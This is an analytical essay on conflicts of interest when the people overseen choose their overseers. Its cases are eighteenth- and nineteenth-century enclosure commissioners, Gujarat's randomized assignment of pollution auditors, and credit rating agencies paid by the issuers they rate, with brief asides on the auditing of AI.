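A second order of 1774 required every enclosure bill to include a clause making the commissioners account for what they spent and what they charged to the owners. The House later replaced this with a stricter rule. Commissioners had to keep a book of accounts at their clerk's office, open to any proprietor at reasonable times until the final settlement, or face a penalty.

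These orders were meant to stop padded bills. The owners still paid, but the orders let them see what they were paying for. Cottagers who owned no land had no such right. The orders may not have achieved much, since John Singleton collected his £760 at Fridaythorpe some forty years after the first of them.

In 1801 a further standing order barred the lord of the manor's bailiff from serving as a commissioner. Hammond and Hammond take the order as a sign of the kind of person landowners had previously thought suitable. It was the first of these rules to limit selection, but landowners could still choose from the remaining candidates. John Hall's later work for Lord Hotham showed that even this limit was weak.

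### The general Act of 1801

Private enclosure Acts repeated many of the same clauses, and lawyers charged for drafting them each time. The Inclosure (Consolidation) Act of 1801 put the common clauses into one statute, which applied unless a private Act provided otherwise. Promoters still had to get a private Act, and they still named their own commissioners in it.

The 1801 Act set a standard oath of impartiality, but commissioners had been swearing similar oaths for decades. Its rule on buying land was a bigger change. According to Hammond and Hammond, a commissioner before 1801 could not buy land in the parish until the award was complete, but could buy it the next day. The Act extended the ban until five years after the award. A commissioner who undervalued a field in order to buy it would now have to wait, and by then the price might well have risen to the field's true value. The ban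 was less useful against someone like Hall, who bought for an employer.

The Act also required a full survey and valuation of the parish, including old enclosures. The surveyor had to swear that it was accurate, and the owners could inspect it. A small owner could then compare the survey with the award, but an accurate survey did not protect him against commissioners who wanted to give the best land to particular owners.

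The Act did little about appeals. It allowed an appeal to Quarter Sessions over parish boundaries and the closing of roads. Hammond and Hammond point out that it made no provision for appeals over claims, although Sir John Sinclair's draft of 1796 had included one. A disappointed claimant could therefore appeal only if the private Act allowed it. Lord Thurlow had told the House of Lords in 1781 that Quarter Sessions did not have time to hear such cases properly.

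None of these changes let anyone dismiss a commissioner for being unfair. The private Act for Badsey in Worcestershire, which the Badsey Society has transcribed, provided for a replacement if a commissioner died, became incapable, or neglected or refused to act. The new commissioner had to be "not interested in the said Division and Inclosure". The grounds for replacement did not cover a commissioner who did the work but favoured a patron.

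### Counting owners as well as acres

Parliament's *Inclosure Act 1836* was a general law that allowed owners to enclose open arable, meadow and pasture without a private Act. It required written consent from two-thirds of the people with an interest in the land, "in Number and Value". Value meant the poor-rate assessment, corrected to the true annual value. This definition ruled out a change of measure halfway through, such as the one at Histon and Impington.

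At least three owners had to call a public meeting before an agreement could bind anyone. They had to give fourteen days' notice on the church door and in a local newspaper. Owners who stayed away could sign the agreement afterwards.

The change greatly increased small owners' formal power. In the invented parish, the three large owners could get a private Act by themselves. Under the 1836 Act they needed twenty-seven of the forty owners to agree, including twenty-four small ones. It is hard to say how often small owners used this power to block a scheme, because proposals that fell short of two-thirds left few records.

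Commissioners were chosen by the same principle. Once the owners had consented, a majority "in Number and Value" of those at a further meeting appointed one or more commissioners, who could have no interest in the land. If everyone attended, neither the large owners nor the small ones could choose alone. But only owners who attended or sent an agent counted. A farmer with five acres might lose a day's work by attending, while a landowner with a steward could send him instead.

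Parliament gave up its review of the commissioners' names in these cases, which probably did small owners little harm, because the committees had mostly used that power for people like Lord Strafford. Tenants lost nothing, since the Act counted freeholders, copyholders and people with at least a hundred years left on a lease, but not a labourer who rented a cottage by the year.

### The central commissioners of 1845

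Lord Lincoln, introducing the bill that became the next general Act, told the Commons that its committees had neglected the rights of the poor in nineteen cases out of twenty. Arthur Young had arrived at the same proportion. Lincoln denied that the neglect was deliberate. He said the committees never learned of a poor man's claims because he could not afford to come to London, pay a barrister and bring witnesses. Another member, Aglionby, had said more bluntly the year before that only members with an interest attended these committees, "being Lords of Manor".

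The UK Parliament's *Inclosure Act 1845* moved the inquiry to the parish and put officials in charge of it. It created a three-member board, the Inclosure Commissioners for England and Wales. A Secretary of State, one of the senior ministers, appointed two of them. The third, who chaired the board, was the minister responsible for the Crown's woods and forests, then Lincoln. The board left the division of land to a valuer, one for each enclosure, who did most of what a commissioner had done under a private Act.

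| | Who selected | Who paid | Who could dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two appointed central commissioners | A Secretary of State | The Treasury, which could pay one of them up to £1,500 a year | A Secretary of State, at any time |
| Assistant commissioners | The central commissioners, with the Treasury's consent | The Treasury, with costs recoverable from the owners | The central commissioners |
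| The valuer | A meeting of the owners, or the central commissioners if its two majorities disagreed | The owners, on terms the central commissioners approved | The central commissioners |

An enclosure now began with an application from people holding at least a third of the land by value. If the central commissioners thought the scheme might be worthwhile, they sent an assistant commissioner to inspect the land and check the applicants' statements. The assistant held one or more meetings in the district, after fourteen days' notice, to hear objections and evidence. The Act did not restrict these meetings to owners, so a cottager could object without going to London. The assistant then had to report in writing, with reasons.

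The central commissioners had to weigh the "Health, Comfort, and Convenience" of people living nearby as well as the advantage to the owners. If they approved, they issued a provisional order setting out the terms, and the owners voted on it. Parliament also had to approve each enclosure of certain land, including manorial waste on which tenants had common rights and any land within fifteen miles of London. Nobody could use the Act to enclose a village green.

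The 1845 Act weakened the protection that the consent rules gave small owners. It required consent from the holders of two-thirds of the interests in the land, measured by value, and dropped the count of owners introduced in 1836, except where the freemen or householders of a town had rights in the land. It also gave the lord of the manor a veto over enclosing the manor's waste. In the invented parish, the three large owners could again carry the vote without any small owner's support, provided the central commissioners thought the scheme a good idea.

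The officials may have had a bias of their own, towards approving enclosures. Parliament had passed the Act, in the words of its title, "to facilitate the Inclosure and Improvement of Commons", so a board that turned down most applications would have seemed to be failing. Assistants earned up to three guineas for each day they worked or travelled, and an enclosure that went ahead could bring them more paid days of hearings. This does not prove that the officials approved schemes they should have refused. But they no longer owed their posts to the landowners of one parish, which removed the most obvious reason for a commissioner to favour those landowners.

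### Who chose the valuer

After the vote, the central commissioners called a meeting of the owners to appoint the valuer, and could send an assistant to preside. A candidate needed a majority of those present or represented, both by number and by value. If no candidate won both majorities, the central commissioners chose the valuer. The vote on the valuer therefore still counted owners by number, which the vote on enclosure no longer did.

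Under this rule, the three large owners in the invented parish, who hold most of the value, and the thirty-seven small owners, who are the majority, can each block the other's candidate but cannot install their own. Because a group that insists on a partisan risks getting a stranger, both have a reason to settle on someone the other side can tolerate, at least if the small owners turn up and vote together. Where small owners stayed at home or voted as their landlord wished, the large owners still chose the commissioner.

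The valuer could not have an interest in the enclosure or manage the estate of anyone who did. This rule would have disqualified both Hall and John Levitt at South Cave. The valuer also could not buy land anywhere in the parish for seven years after the award, two years longer than under the 1801 Act.

The owners could agree a fee with the valuer and give written instructions, for example on where to put the roads. They had to send both to the central commissioners, who could refuse or change them. If the commissioners changed the instructions, the owners had to approve the new version by both majorities, or the enclosure stopped. The commissioners could therefore block improper instructions but not impose their own. They also had to approve the valuer's charges after an audit, and they put the estimates of expenses to a meeting before approving them.

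The UK Parliament also made it cheaper to challenge a decision than it had been for John Tupp of Horton, who spent five years in and out of court over a brook. The valuer had to display the rulings on claims in the parish for at least thirty days. Anyone dissatisfied could write to the central commissioners, who had to rehear the claim or send an assistant to do it. The commissioners could also reopen a ruling without a complaint if they thought the valuer had made a mistake. A claimant who lost again could still go to a jury.

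Section 54 let the valuer or the commissioners allow a claim that no court would have upheld, if the claimants could prove that they had enjoyed the right for sixty years. Henry Eady of Burton Latimer, with his sixty years in the parish, would have been an ideal witness. But the section did not require them to allow such claims, and a valuer who preferred to follow the strict law could still turn them down.

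### The removal of John Dawe

The power to dismiss was not just a formality. At Headley in Hampshire the first valuer for the enclosure of four commons was John Dawe, a land surveyor who lived in the parish. On 6 December 1851 the central commissioners removed Dawe for neglect. Three days later they appointed another surveyor, Edward Hewett of Winchfield, who recorded the change at the head of the new award. (The case sometimes appears under 1859, the date of an official copy.)

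The owners had presumably chosen Dawe, since that was the usual procedure, but they did not choose the replacement, Hewett. When the central commissioners removed a valuer, the Act let them fill the vacancy themselves, so the owners could not appoint another just like the last one. Hewett held the remaining meetings and drew up a report with maps. The central commissioners then had the objections heard before they authorised the award.

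Removing a valuer would have been much harder under a private Act. But Hewett mentions only neglect, which is easier to prove than bias. If a valuer misses meetings or never finishes the map, everyone can cite the failure, including the large owners. From its office in London, the board would have found it much harder to catch a valuer who worked promptly but gave the squire the better soil. One removal for neglect shows that the board was willing to use its power, but it is little evidence of what the board did about favouritism.

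### How little the public got

The central commissioners could set aside land for people who had no claim to it, but the Act kept the amounts small. For "exercise and recreation" they could require at most ten acres in a parish of 10,000 people or more, eight acres above 5,000, five above 2,000, and four in smaller parishes. Assuming Burton Latimer had fewer than 2,000 people, the commissioners could have required at most four acres of its 800-acre wold for recreation, or half of 1 per cent.

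The commissioners could also require land for the labouring poor, and Parliament set no maximum for this. But the allotment carried a rent-charge, payable to people who received land in the enclosure. Both kinds of reservation were optional. If the commissioners reserved nothing, the only sanction was that they had to give Parliament their reasons in their annual report.

These limits had nothing to do with who appointed the commissioners. A perfectly impartial board would have faced the same ceiling of four acres.

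Central supervision also reached only those landowners who applied for it. Epping Forest, on the edge of London, was a royal forest with about 6,000 acres of open land. The lords of the local manors claimed a customary right to enclose it, and by 1870 they or their buyers had fenced about half. The government first responded with a bill that would have given the lords 2,000 of the 3,000 acres still open, sold 400 to compensate the commoners, and left 600 for the public.

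The philosopher John Stuart Mill moved that the Commons Preservation Society, a campaign group, fight the bill, and the society agreed. Some members wanted to accept the bill as a basis for compromise, but their amendment lost by one vote. The government withdrew the bill. In 1871 the Corporation of London, the City's governing body, sued the lords on behalf of the commoners. In 1874 the judge, Sir George Jessel, ruled that the lords had taken "other persons' property without their consent" and ordered them to pull down every fence put up in the twenty years before the suit.

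A royal commission was investigating the forest at the same time, and its history shows the danger of relying on government appointment alone. Nobody who had enclosed land in the forest had chosen the commissioners, and they agreed with Jessel that the enclosures were unlawful. Yet in 1877 they proposed that people who had acquired the land from the lords should keep it and pay rent, which meant the forest would have lost about 700 acres. The Society and others objected. In 1878 Parliament ordered the return of the land, except for existing houses and their gardens, and made the Corporation responsible for keeping the forest open.

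The Corporation had paid for the lawsuit that saved the forest, but it opposed a claim to compensation by the people of Loughton, who had always cut branches there for winter fuel. It used the old argument from Gateward's case that people could not hold such rights merely as inhabitants. Lord Hobhouse, the arbitrator, listened to old people describe the custom and accepted it despite that argument.

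By then Parliament had also changed the test for enclosure. The Commons Act of 1876 required promoters to show that a scheme would benefit the neighbourhood as well as the owners. It also offered an alternative called regulation, which put a common under formal management and left it open. Some later schemes combined enclosure and regulation. At Hendy Bank in mid-Wales in 1880, for example, the public kept a right of access to the enclosed land.

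Parliament also checked the officials' work more closely. The central body changed its name several times and was called the Land Commissioners for England from 1882 to 1889, according to The National Archives. In those years, according to Hansard, the Commons appointed a select committee to examine every enclosure or regulation order that the Land Commissioners recommended. No bill to confirm an order could be introduced until the committee had considered the order, and the committee could advise the House to reject it or change its terms.

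In 1911 a minister told the Commons that the general Acts had enclosed 534,618 acres in England and 113,505 in Wales between 1845 and 1899, about 648,000 in all (Hansard, 1911). The government had no figure for the years before 1845. About 615,000 of the 648,000 acres had been enclosed by 1869, which leaves only about 33,000 for the next thirty years. The campaigners and the 1876 Act were partly responsible for the slowdown, but grain prices also fell sharply from the late 1870s, which made poor land less attractive to enclose.

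## The Gujarat experiment: pollution auditors assigned at random

In 2009 and 2010, pollution regulators in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, worked with four economists on an experiment with 473 factories. About half kept choosing their own pollution auditors, and the rest had to use auditors whom the researchers picked at random. The experiment came close to a test that historians cannot run, which is to repeat an enclosure with different commissioners and see how much the choice mattered. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the randomly assigned auditors passed far fewer dirty factories, and that the dirtiest factories then polluted less.

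### How factories hired their auditors

The audit system began with a lawsuit in 1995, when farmers sued the state government for letting factories dump effluent in the Kharicut irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie funds evaluations of development policy and helped to pay for the experiment.) The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering heavily polluting factories to have a yearly audit by an outside firm. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator, continued its own inspections, but it had too few staff for the roughly 20,000 plants it regulated.

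Each factory chose and paid its auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, take air and water samples, and report to the factory and the board.

The system had formal safeguards. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could remove an auditor who filed false reports. A team could audit at most fifteen plants a year. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the plant also chose the firm that replaced it.

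Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Factories in the ordinary system reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At these prices, many auditors could not have taken all the required samples. The board did not trust the reports and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry then went to court and failed to get the audits abolished, arguing partly that the board did not follow up on them.

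### What the experiment changed

The 473 factories were small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left 240 in the old one.

In the new system, a factory had to use the auditor the researchers assigned to it. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover proper sampling and leave a modest profit. The researchers raised this money for the study, so the experiment did not test whether factories would pay into such a pool.

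Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced back-checks on a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same points, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the first year the auditors knew about the back-checks, but the researchers had not specified any penalty for inaccuracy. In the second year the researchers linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

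Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories in the old system, without warning the factories' auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and measured pollution in both groups.

### Reported and measured pollution

Auditors in the old system often reported that a factory was just inside the legal limit. For particulates, the soot and dust from a boiler chimney, they put 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The back-checks found only 19 per cent of plants in that range. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the limit, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent were. In 29 per cent of readings across all pollutants, auditors reported a level within the limit when the true level was above it.

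Some of the gap between reported and measured pollution could have an innocent explanation. Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters properly that day, while the back-checks were unannounced. But that wouldn't explain why reported readings fell just under the limit so regularly, or why the gap was much smaller in the new system, where factories also knew the audit date.

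The new system cut false passes by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings, but auditors still made up some results. They reported particulate levels just under the limit at 39 per cent of plants, while back-checks found such levels at 14 per cent.

Better auditors might have signed up for the new system, but that does not seem to explain the result. Fifteen audit firms worked in both systems during the second year, and nine had done so in the first. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it worked under the new rules. On average, it also reported higher pollution. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in water, the difference came to about 27 milligrams a litre, when the legal limit was 30. (When Duflo and colleagues compare these firms' readings with the back-checks, for which they had far fewer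 readings, the estimate is less certain.)

About six months after the last audit, pollution at factories in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings cuts the estimate by up to half. The researchers argue against a cap because those factories had been breaking the rules for years.

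The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the factories that cut their pollution had been so far above it. These factories were also the most likely to be punished if an auditor reported honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than one in ten cases where a plant was less than 50 per cent over the limit, but in more than seven in ten where it was over ten times the limit. An accurate audit gave a factory little reason to cut pollution unless the board was likely to act on the findings.

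It is unsurprising that auditors did better when the audited firm neither picked nor paid them, but hardly anyone could have guessed the size of the change, or that pollution would fall much more in water than in air. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) questioned whether anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn the first point. He called the old system a straw man, and pointed out that some Indian states already used random, independent audits for small public works such as school buildings. But Duflo and colleagues knew of no other audit market in which the audited firm did not hire the auditor, so the old system was a fair comparison.

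### Why a lenient report paid

An auditor might pass a dirty factory even without a bribe, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the factory is worth 500 in future fees and an honest report carries a 60 per cent chance of losing them, for an expected cost of 300. A false pass carries a 10 per cent chance of a penalty of 2,000, mostly from lost income if the board strikes the auditor off, for an expected cost of 200. The auditor is therefore better off by 100, on average, giving the false pass.

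More generally, leniency pays when *q* × *F* is greater than *d* × *P*, where *q* is the chance that a harsh report loses the client, *F* is the client's future fees, *d* is the chance of detection and *P* is the penalty. Assignment reduces *q* to zero because the factory cannot replace its auditor. Back-checks raise *d*, in this example from 10 to 25 per cent.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of a harsh report | Expected cost of a false pass | What pays |
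|---|---|---|---|
| The factory chooses and pays | 300 | 200 | False pass |
| The factory chooses, a pool pays | 300 | 200 | False pass |
| The factory chooses, with back-checks | 300 | 500 | Harsh report |
| An outsider assigns the auditor | 0 | 200 | Harsh report |
| An outsider assigns the auditor, with back-checks | 0 | 500 | Harsh report |

Paying auditors from a pooled fund changes little if factories still choose them. A factory can no longer withhold this year's fee or haggle over it, but it can hire a more agreeable auditor next year. Small landowners likewise helped pay the enclosure commissioners but gained little influence, because the large owners had chosen the commissioners. Some people have proposed a pooled fund for AI evaluators, which would have the same weakness if developers still chose their evaluators.

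On these figures, either random assignment or back-checks would be enough alone. Duflo and colleagues think each part of the package depended on the others, and changing the figures slightly shows how this could happen.

Even with back-checks, a reputation for leniency is worth having when factories choose their auditors. If a second factory of the same value hears about the harsh report and is just as likely to avoid the auditor, an honest report costs the auditor 600, which is more than the 500 the auditor risks with a false pass.

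Assignment without back-checks fails if honest work is expensive. Suppose proper sampling costs the auditor 250 more than making up the readings. The honest auditor is then 250 worse off and the dishonest one only 200. A higher fee does not remove this temptation, because the dishonest auditor collects it too. It does give both of them more to lose if the board strikes them off. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

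A factory can also offer a bribe to an auditor it did not choose. With random assignment but no back-checks, a bribe of more than 200 would be enough to get a false pass, ignoring the cost of sampling. With back-checks, the bribe would have to exceed 500.

Reputation could encourage auditors to be honest, as the Board of Agriculture had argued about enclosure commissioners. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors in Gujarat could charge more. This was evidently not enough to keep auditors honest, since 29 per cent of readings in that market were false passes.

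### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factories. The sample was too small to test each change separately, so every factory in the new system got randomly assigned auditors, pooled pay and back-checks together.

The evidence on the other parts is weaker. When the researchers linked pay to accuracy at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the old system, after falling until then. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but it started everywhere in the new system at once, so something else could have caused the jump. Back-checks may also have had their own effect, because auditors in the old system reported more accurately after the colleges had back-checked one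 of their clients.

There is no comparable evidence for assignment, although the experiment is famous largely because of it. Puig and Strezhnev's study of arbitrators isolates the effect of appointment much better, but it used hypothetical cases, while the Gujarat auditors were reporting on real factories that could lose their electricity. I put more weight on the two studies together than on either alone. They suggest that selection matters but don't show how much it matters in practice.

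The auditors in Gujarat were also measuring a physical quantity, which someone else could measure again. Emissions vary from day to day, so a single mismatch proves little, but over many checks an honest auditor's readings should be too high about as often as too low. Much of an enclosure commissioner's work, though, required judgement. A second surveyor could have measured a field at South Dalton again and got the same acreage, but two honest valuers might have disagreed about its worth, or about whether a cottager's claim was valid. A back-check on such a judgement might show only that the second inspector had a different opinion.

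The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors they were checking. They suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where the work is complex, as in financial accounting, because a new auditor needs time to learn a client's books.

The researchers estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and that the reduction in pollution was worth about $7,300. They describe these figures as tentative, and their estimate of what the factories spent on cutting pollution is incomplete.

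### What Gujarat kept

In 2012 the board's leaders approved the new system of random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks by academic auditors. The High Court had created the audits, so it had to approve any change, and it did so only in 2015.

Gujarat then adopted random assignment across the state, with factories paying a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research centre to which the four economists belong, describes software that assigns the auditors at random, so that neither they nor the board's officials can decide who audits a particular factory. The board was still using this method five years later. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reproduces an order in which the board promised to allot auditors "through randomization" for 2020–21.

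The board did not adopt the back-checks. 3ie reports that, as of 2019, the board's officials reviewed the audit reports themselves but sent nobody to repeat the measurements. A former official said that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have prevented the board from doing more.

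Assigning auditors still removes their fear of losing a client, so the reform may well have kept much of its value. But the board had dropped the part that made it risky to take bribes or invent readings, and nobody seems to have published a new measurement of how often auditors falsely pass plants.

The Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), India's national auditor, reviewed the audits of 26 industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19 in *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat. The auditors' air readings did not match those from the state pollution control board's inspections or, where factories had them, from continuous monitors. Auditors calculated the total quantity of pollution emitted in only six of the audit reports, and five of those calculations were wrong. They measured noise only in the daytime, although the limits differ at night. The board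 had not raised the missing emissions figures or the noise readings with the auditors, and it did not publish the audit reports.

These findings suggest that the board was not checking the auditors' reports carefully. It would have struggled to do so, because between 2007–08 and 2019–20 the number of permits it oversaw under the main pollution laws more than tripled, from 9,251 to 30,964, while the number of samples it took each year rose by only a quarter. The state also abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018. The findings do not prove that auditors had gone back to underreporting factories' pollution. The chapter does not say whether their readings were too low or just different, and the units included refineries and power stations, which were much larger than the factories in the experiment.

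### Other states and the national rules

Other states were slow to copy Gujarat, although national bodies kept recommending the scheme. In a circular, the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) planned to choose auditors at random from its own panel for factories with medium pollution potential. Factories that submitted an audit would be exempt from routine inspection. The plan would have made auditors more independent, but it would also have removed one of the few ways to catch a dishonest one. According to 3ie, neither Odisha nor Andhra Pradesh, which had also consulted on the idea, changed its system.

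The national government went further in August 2025, when the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules. Rule 13 requires that auditors be assigned to projects at random. Rule 14 leaves fees to later guidelines. Government inspectors keep their existing role, and if an official's report conflicts with an auditor's, the official's report is final.

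The rules are less clear about who chooses the auditor than rule 13 suggests. Rule 3 lists, among an auditor's tasks, audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company that runs the project). This may refer only to voluntary audits. If it also covers legally required audits, companies could still choose their own auditors, a power that the Gujarat experiment took away.

Legal critics argue in Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* that gaps in transparency and in auditors' authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. The rules require auditors to keep project information strictly confidential, and they treat unauthorised disclosure as misconduct. In June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, presented the audits as a way to curb illegal mining (ANI, *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining*, 2026).

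The economists went on to test other ways of controlling pollution and do not seem to have repeated the audit experiment. In Surat they helped set up a market in which factories trade permits to emit particulates. Continuous monitors in the chimneys send readings to the regulator, so it relies less on visiting auditors. According to J-PAL, factories in the market cut their emissions by 20 to 30 per cent compared with those outside it.

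## Credit rating agencies paid by the issuers they rate

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt in full. The borrower, known as the issuer, is usually a company or government that sells bonds to investors. Agencies give ratings as letter grades, from AAA for the safest debt down to D. Debt rated BBB- or higher is investment grade, and anything lower is "junk". Each step on the scale, such as from AA to AA-, is called a notch.

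An issuer normally chooses the rating agency and pays it, as the Gujarat factories did with their auditors before the reform. Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch dominate the business. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024) puts their combined share at 91 per cent of the industry's revenue and about 95 per cent of outstanding ratings.

Ratings also have legal force. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, began using them to set how much capital brokers must hold against their bonds. State insurance regulators use them similarly. An investor under such a rule may want a high rating even if it is inaccurate.

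Investors used to pay for ratings, mainly by buying the agencies' manuals. Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Nobody is sure why, but one explainer, *Q. How do the rating agencies earn their living?*, suggests that investors had begun photocopying the manuals, and that issuers would pay because they needed ratings to sell bonds to regulated institutions.

When issuers began paying for ratings, they also gained the power to choose who rated them. An agency that sold manuals to investors could rate a bond whether or not the issuer liked the result. Under the new arrangement, an agency loses its fee if the issuer goes to a competitor.

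### Catering and shopping

An agency may soften its judgement to win or keep an issuer's business, which economists call catering. A Gujarat auditor who feared losing a client had the same incentive. In rating shopping, the issuer asks several agencies for a preliminary opinion, then hires the most favourable agency and publishes only its rating. Shopping can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest.

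Suppose each agency rates a bond correctly half the time, one notch too high a quarter of the time, and one notch too low a quarter of the time. Their errors are independent, and the issuer publishes the highest rating it receives.

| Agencies the issuer asks | Chance that the published rating is too high | Chance that it is too low | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 25% | None |
| Two | 44% | 6% | 0.38 notches too high |
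| Three | 58% | 2% | 0.56 notches too high |

With three agencies, the published rating is too high more than half the time and almost never too low. If the errors were three notches instead of one, the published rating would be about 1.7 notches too high on average. Ratings shopping should therefore do the most harm with new and complicated securities, because agencies are more likely to disagree about them.

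A back-check would not catch this, because all of one agency's opinions in the example, taken together, are unbiased. The bias comes from the issuer throwing some of them away. Requiring issuers to publish every preliminary rating would solve this problem but would do little about an agency that had already softened its opinion. A lord of the manor who picked a commissioner known to share his views was shopping in much the same way.

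### When S&P began charging issuers

The change at S&P gave economists a rare chance to compare ratings before and after issuers began to pay. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, studied corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 that both S&P and Moody's had rated. Moody's charged issuers throughout. A stronger economy or safer companies should have raised both agencies' ratings.

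While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did, on average. After S&P also began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about 20 per cent of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. This cut the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

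The published version of *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) finds that S&P raised its ratings only where it could expect higher fees or where the issuer's credit was weaker, which are the cases where it would have gained most from catering to issuers.

The study shows that S&P's ratings moved in the issuers' favour, but not that the new ratings were wrong. Issuers may tell an agency more when they pay it, so S&P may have learned good news it had missed before. Later research gives this some support, since agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. But a better-informed agency can still favour its clients. The study also cannot separate the effect of issuers paying the agency from the effect of issuers choosing it, because both began with S&P's switch.

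### Mortgage securities before 2008

A mortgage-backed security pays investors from a pool of home loans. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools debts, often mortgage-backed securities, and divides the income into slices called tranches. Investors in the AAA tranche get paid first. If an agency will rate a larger tranche AAA, the issuer can sell more of the deal as very safe.

Rating mortgage-backed securities was profitable for the agencies. Private firms issued $126 billion of them in 2000 and $1.145 trillion in 2006. By early 2007, structured finance, the category that includes these securities, reportedly brought in 53 per cent of Moody's revenue. The agencies later downgraded many of the securities they had rated AAA, often to below investment grade.

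In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the AAA tranches that a leading agency approved for 916 CDOs with those its own main model implied. The agency often approved a larger tranche than the model implied. It tended to add more when the model implied a smaller tranche, and the usual features of a deal did not explain the additions well.

The CDOs with larger adjustments suffered worse downgrades later, which suggests the analysts were not correcting for something the model had missed. The agencies commonly argue that they, like many respected forecasters, expected house prices to hold up. That may explain why the models were too optimistic, but not why an agency was so often more generous than its own model.

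Agencies also employed separate staff to monitor ratings after a deal had closed, when there was no longer a sale to win. If the staff rating new deals had followed the monitors' procedures, at least one AAA tranche in about 20 per cent of CDOs would have failed the main criteria.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tried to distinguish the two mechanisms. They found that tranches rated AAA by both S&P and Moody's were more likely to default than tranches rated AAA by only one of them. If agencies were honest and issuers shopped, the tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer, because the others may have failed to get AAA from the second agency.

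S&P and Moody's often disagreed about the quality of the debts in a CDO and how likely those debts were to default together, yet they typically approved AAA tranches of identical size. Each agency raised its result when its rival's assumptions were more favourable. The initial disagreements they had ignored later helped predict which agency would downgrade further. This suggests that the agencies were catering to issuers, although issuers may also have shopped for favourable ratings.

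### Where reputation held

Corporate bond ratings reportedly did not have the same problems during the crisis, even though issuers paid for those too. *Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2009) examined whether companies get additional ratings for a bond to give investors more information, to shop for a better grade, or to satisfy a regulation that depends on ratings. The evidence supported only the last of these.

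Investors may also discount a generous rating. Badoer, Demiroglu and James, in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, found that they demand more interest when the rating an issuer paid for is higher than one from an agency paid by investors. An issuer then gains less from a flattering grade. (James had worked for S&P as a paid expert in litigation over structured products, but the paper says that this did not affect the results.)

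The 1974 results are consistent with this, since S&P did not change its ratings where the fees were small and the credit was good. Investors could also judge an agency's corporate bond ratings against a long record of defaults. Complex mortgage products had little track record across economic cycles, so an agency could be lenient for years before anyone could prove it. A bank that arranged CDOs could bring an agency a series of deals, while an ordinary company might issue a bond only occasionally.

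An agency with a good reputation may still choose to sacrifice it for more business. Moody's employees told Congress that the firm's culture changed after it went public, and that managers encouraged staff to focus on revenue and market share. More competition may not help either, because a new agency needs clients before it has a reputation to lose.

### The Franken amendment

In May 2010 the Senate passed a version of what became the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law responding to the crisis. It included an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board would assign an agency to each new structured finance product. Issuers would no longer have chosen the agency for the first rating, much as factories in Gujarat no longer chose their auditors. The amendment now comes up in debates over AI auditing.

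Congress kept the idea in the final Act but made it conditional. The U.S. Code required the SEC to study assignment and report within twenty-four months. The SEC "shall" then create a system that prevents the issuer, sponsor or underwriter from selecting the agency, but only as it "determines is necessary or appropriate". If the SEC acts, it must use Franken's design unless it finds a better one.

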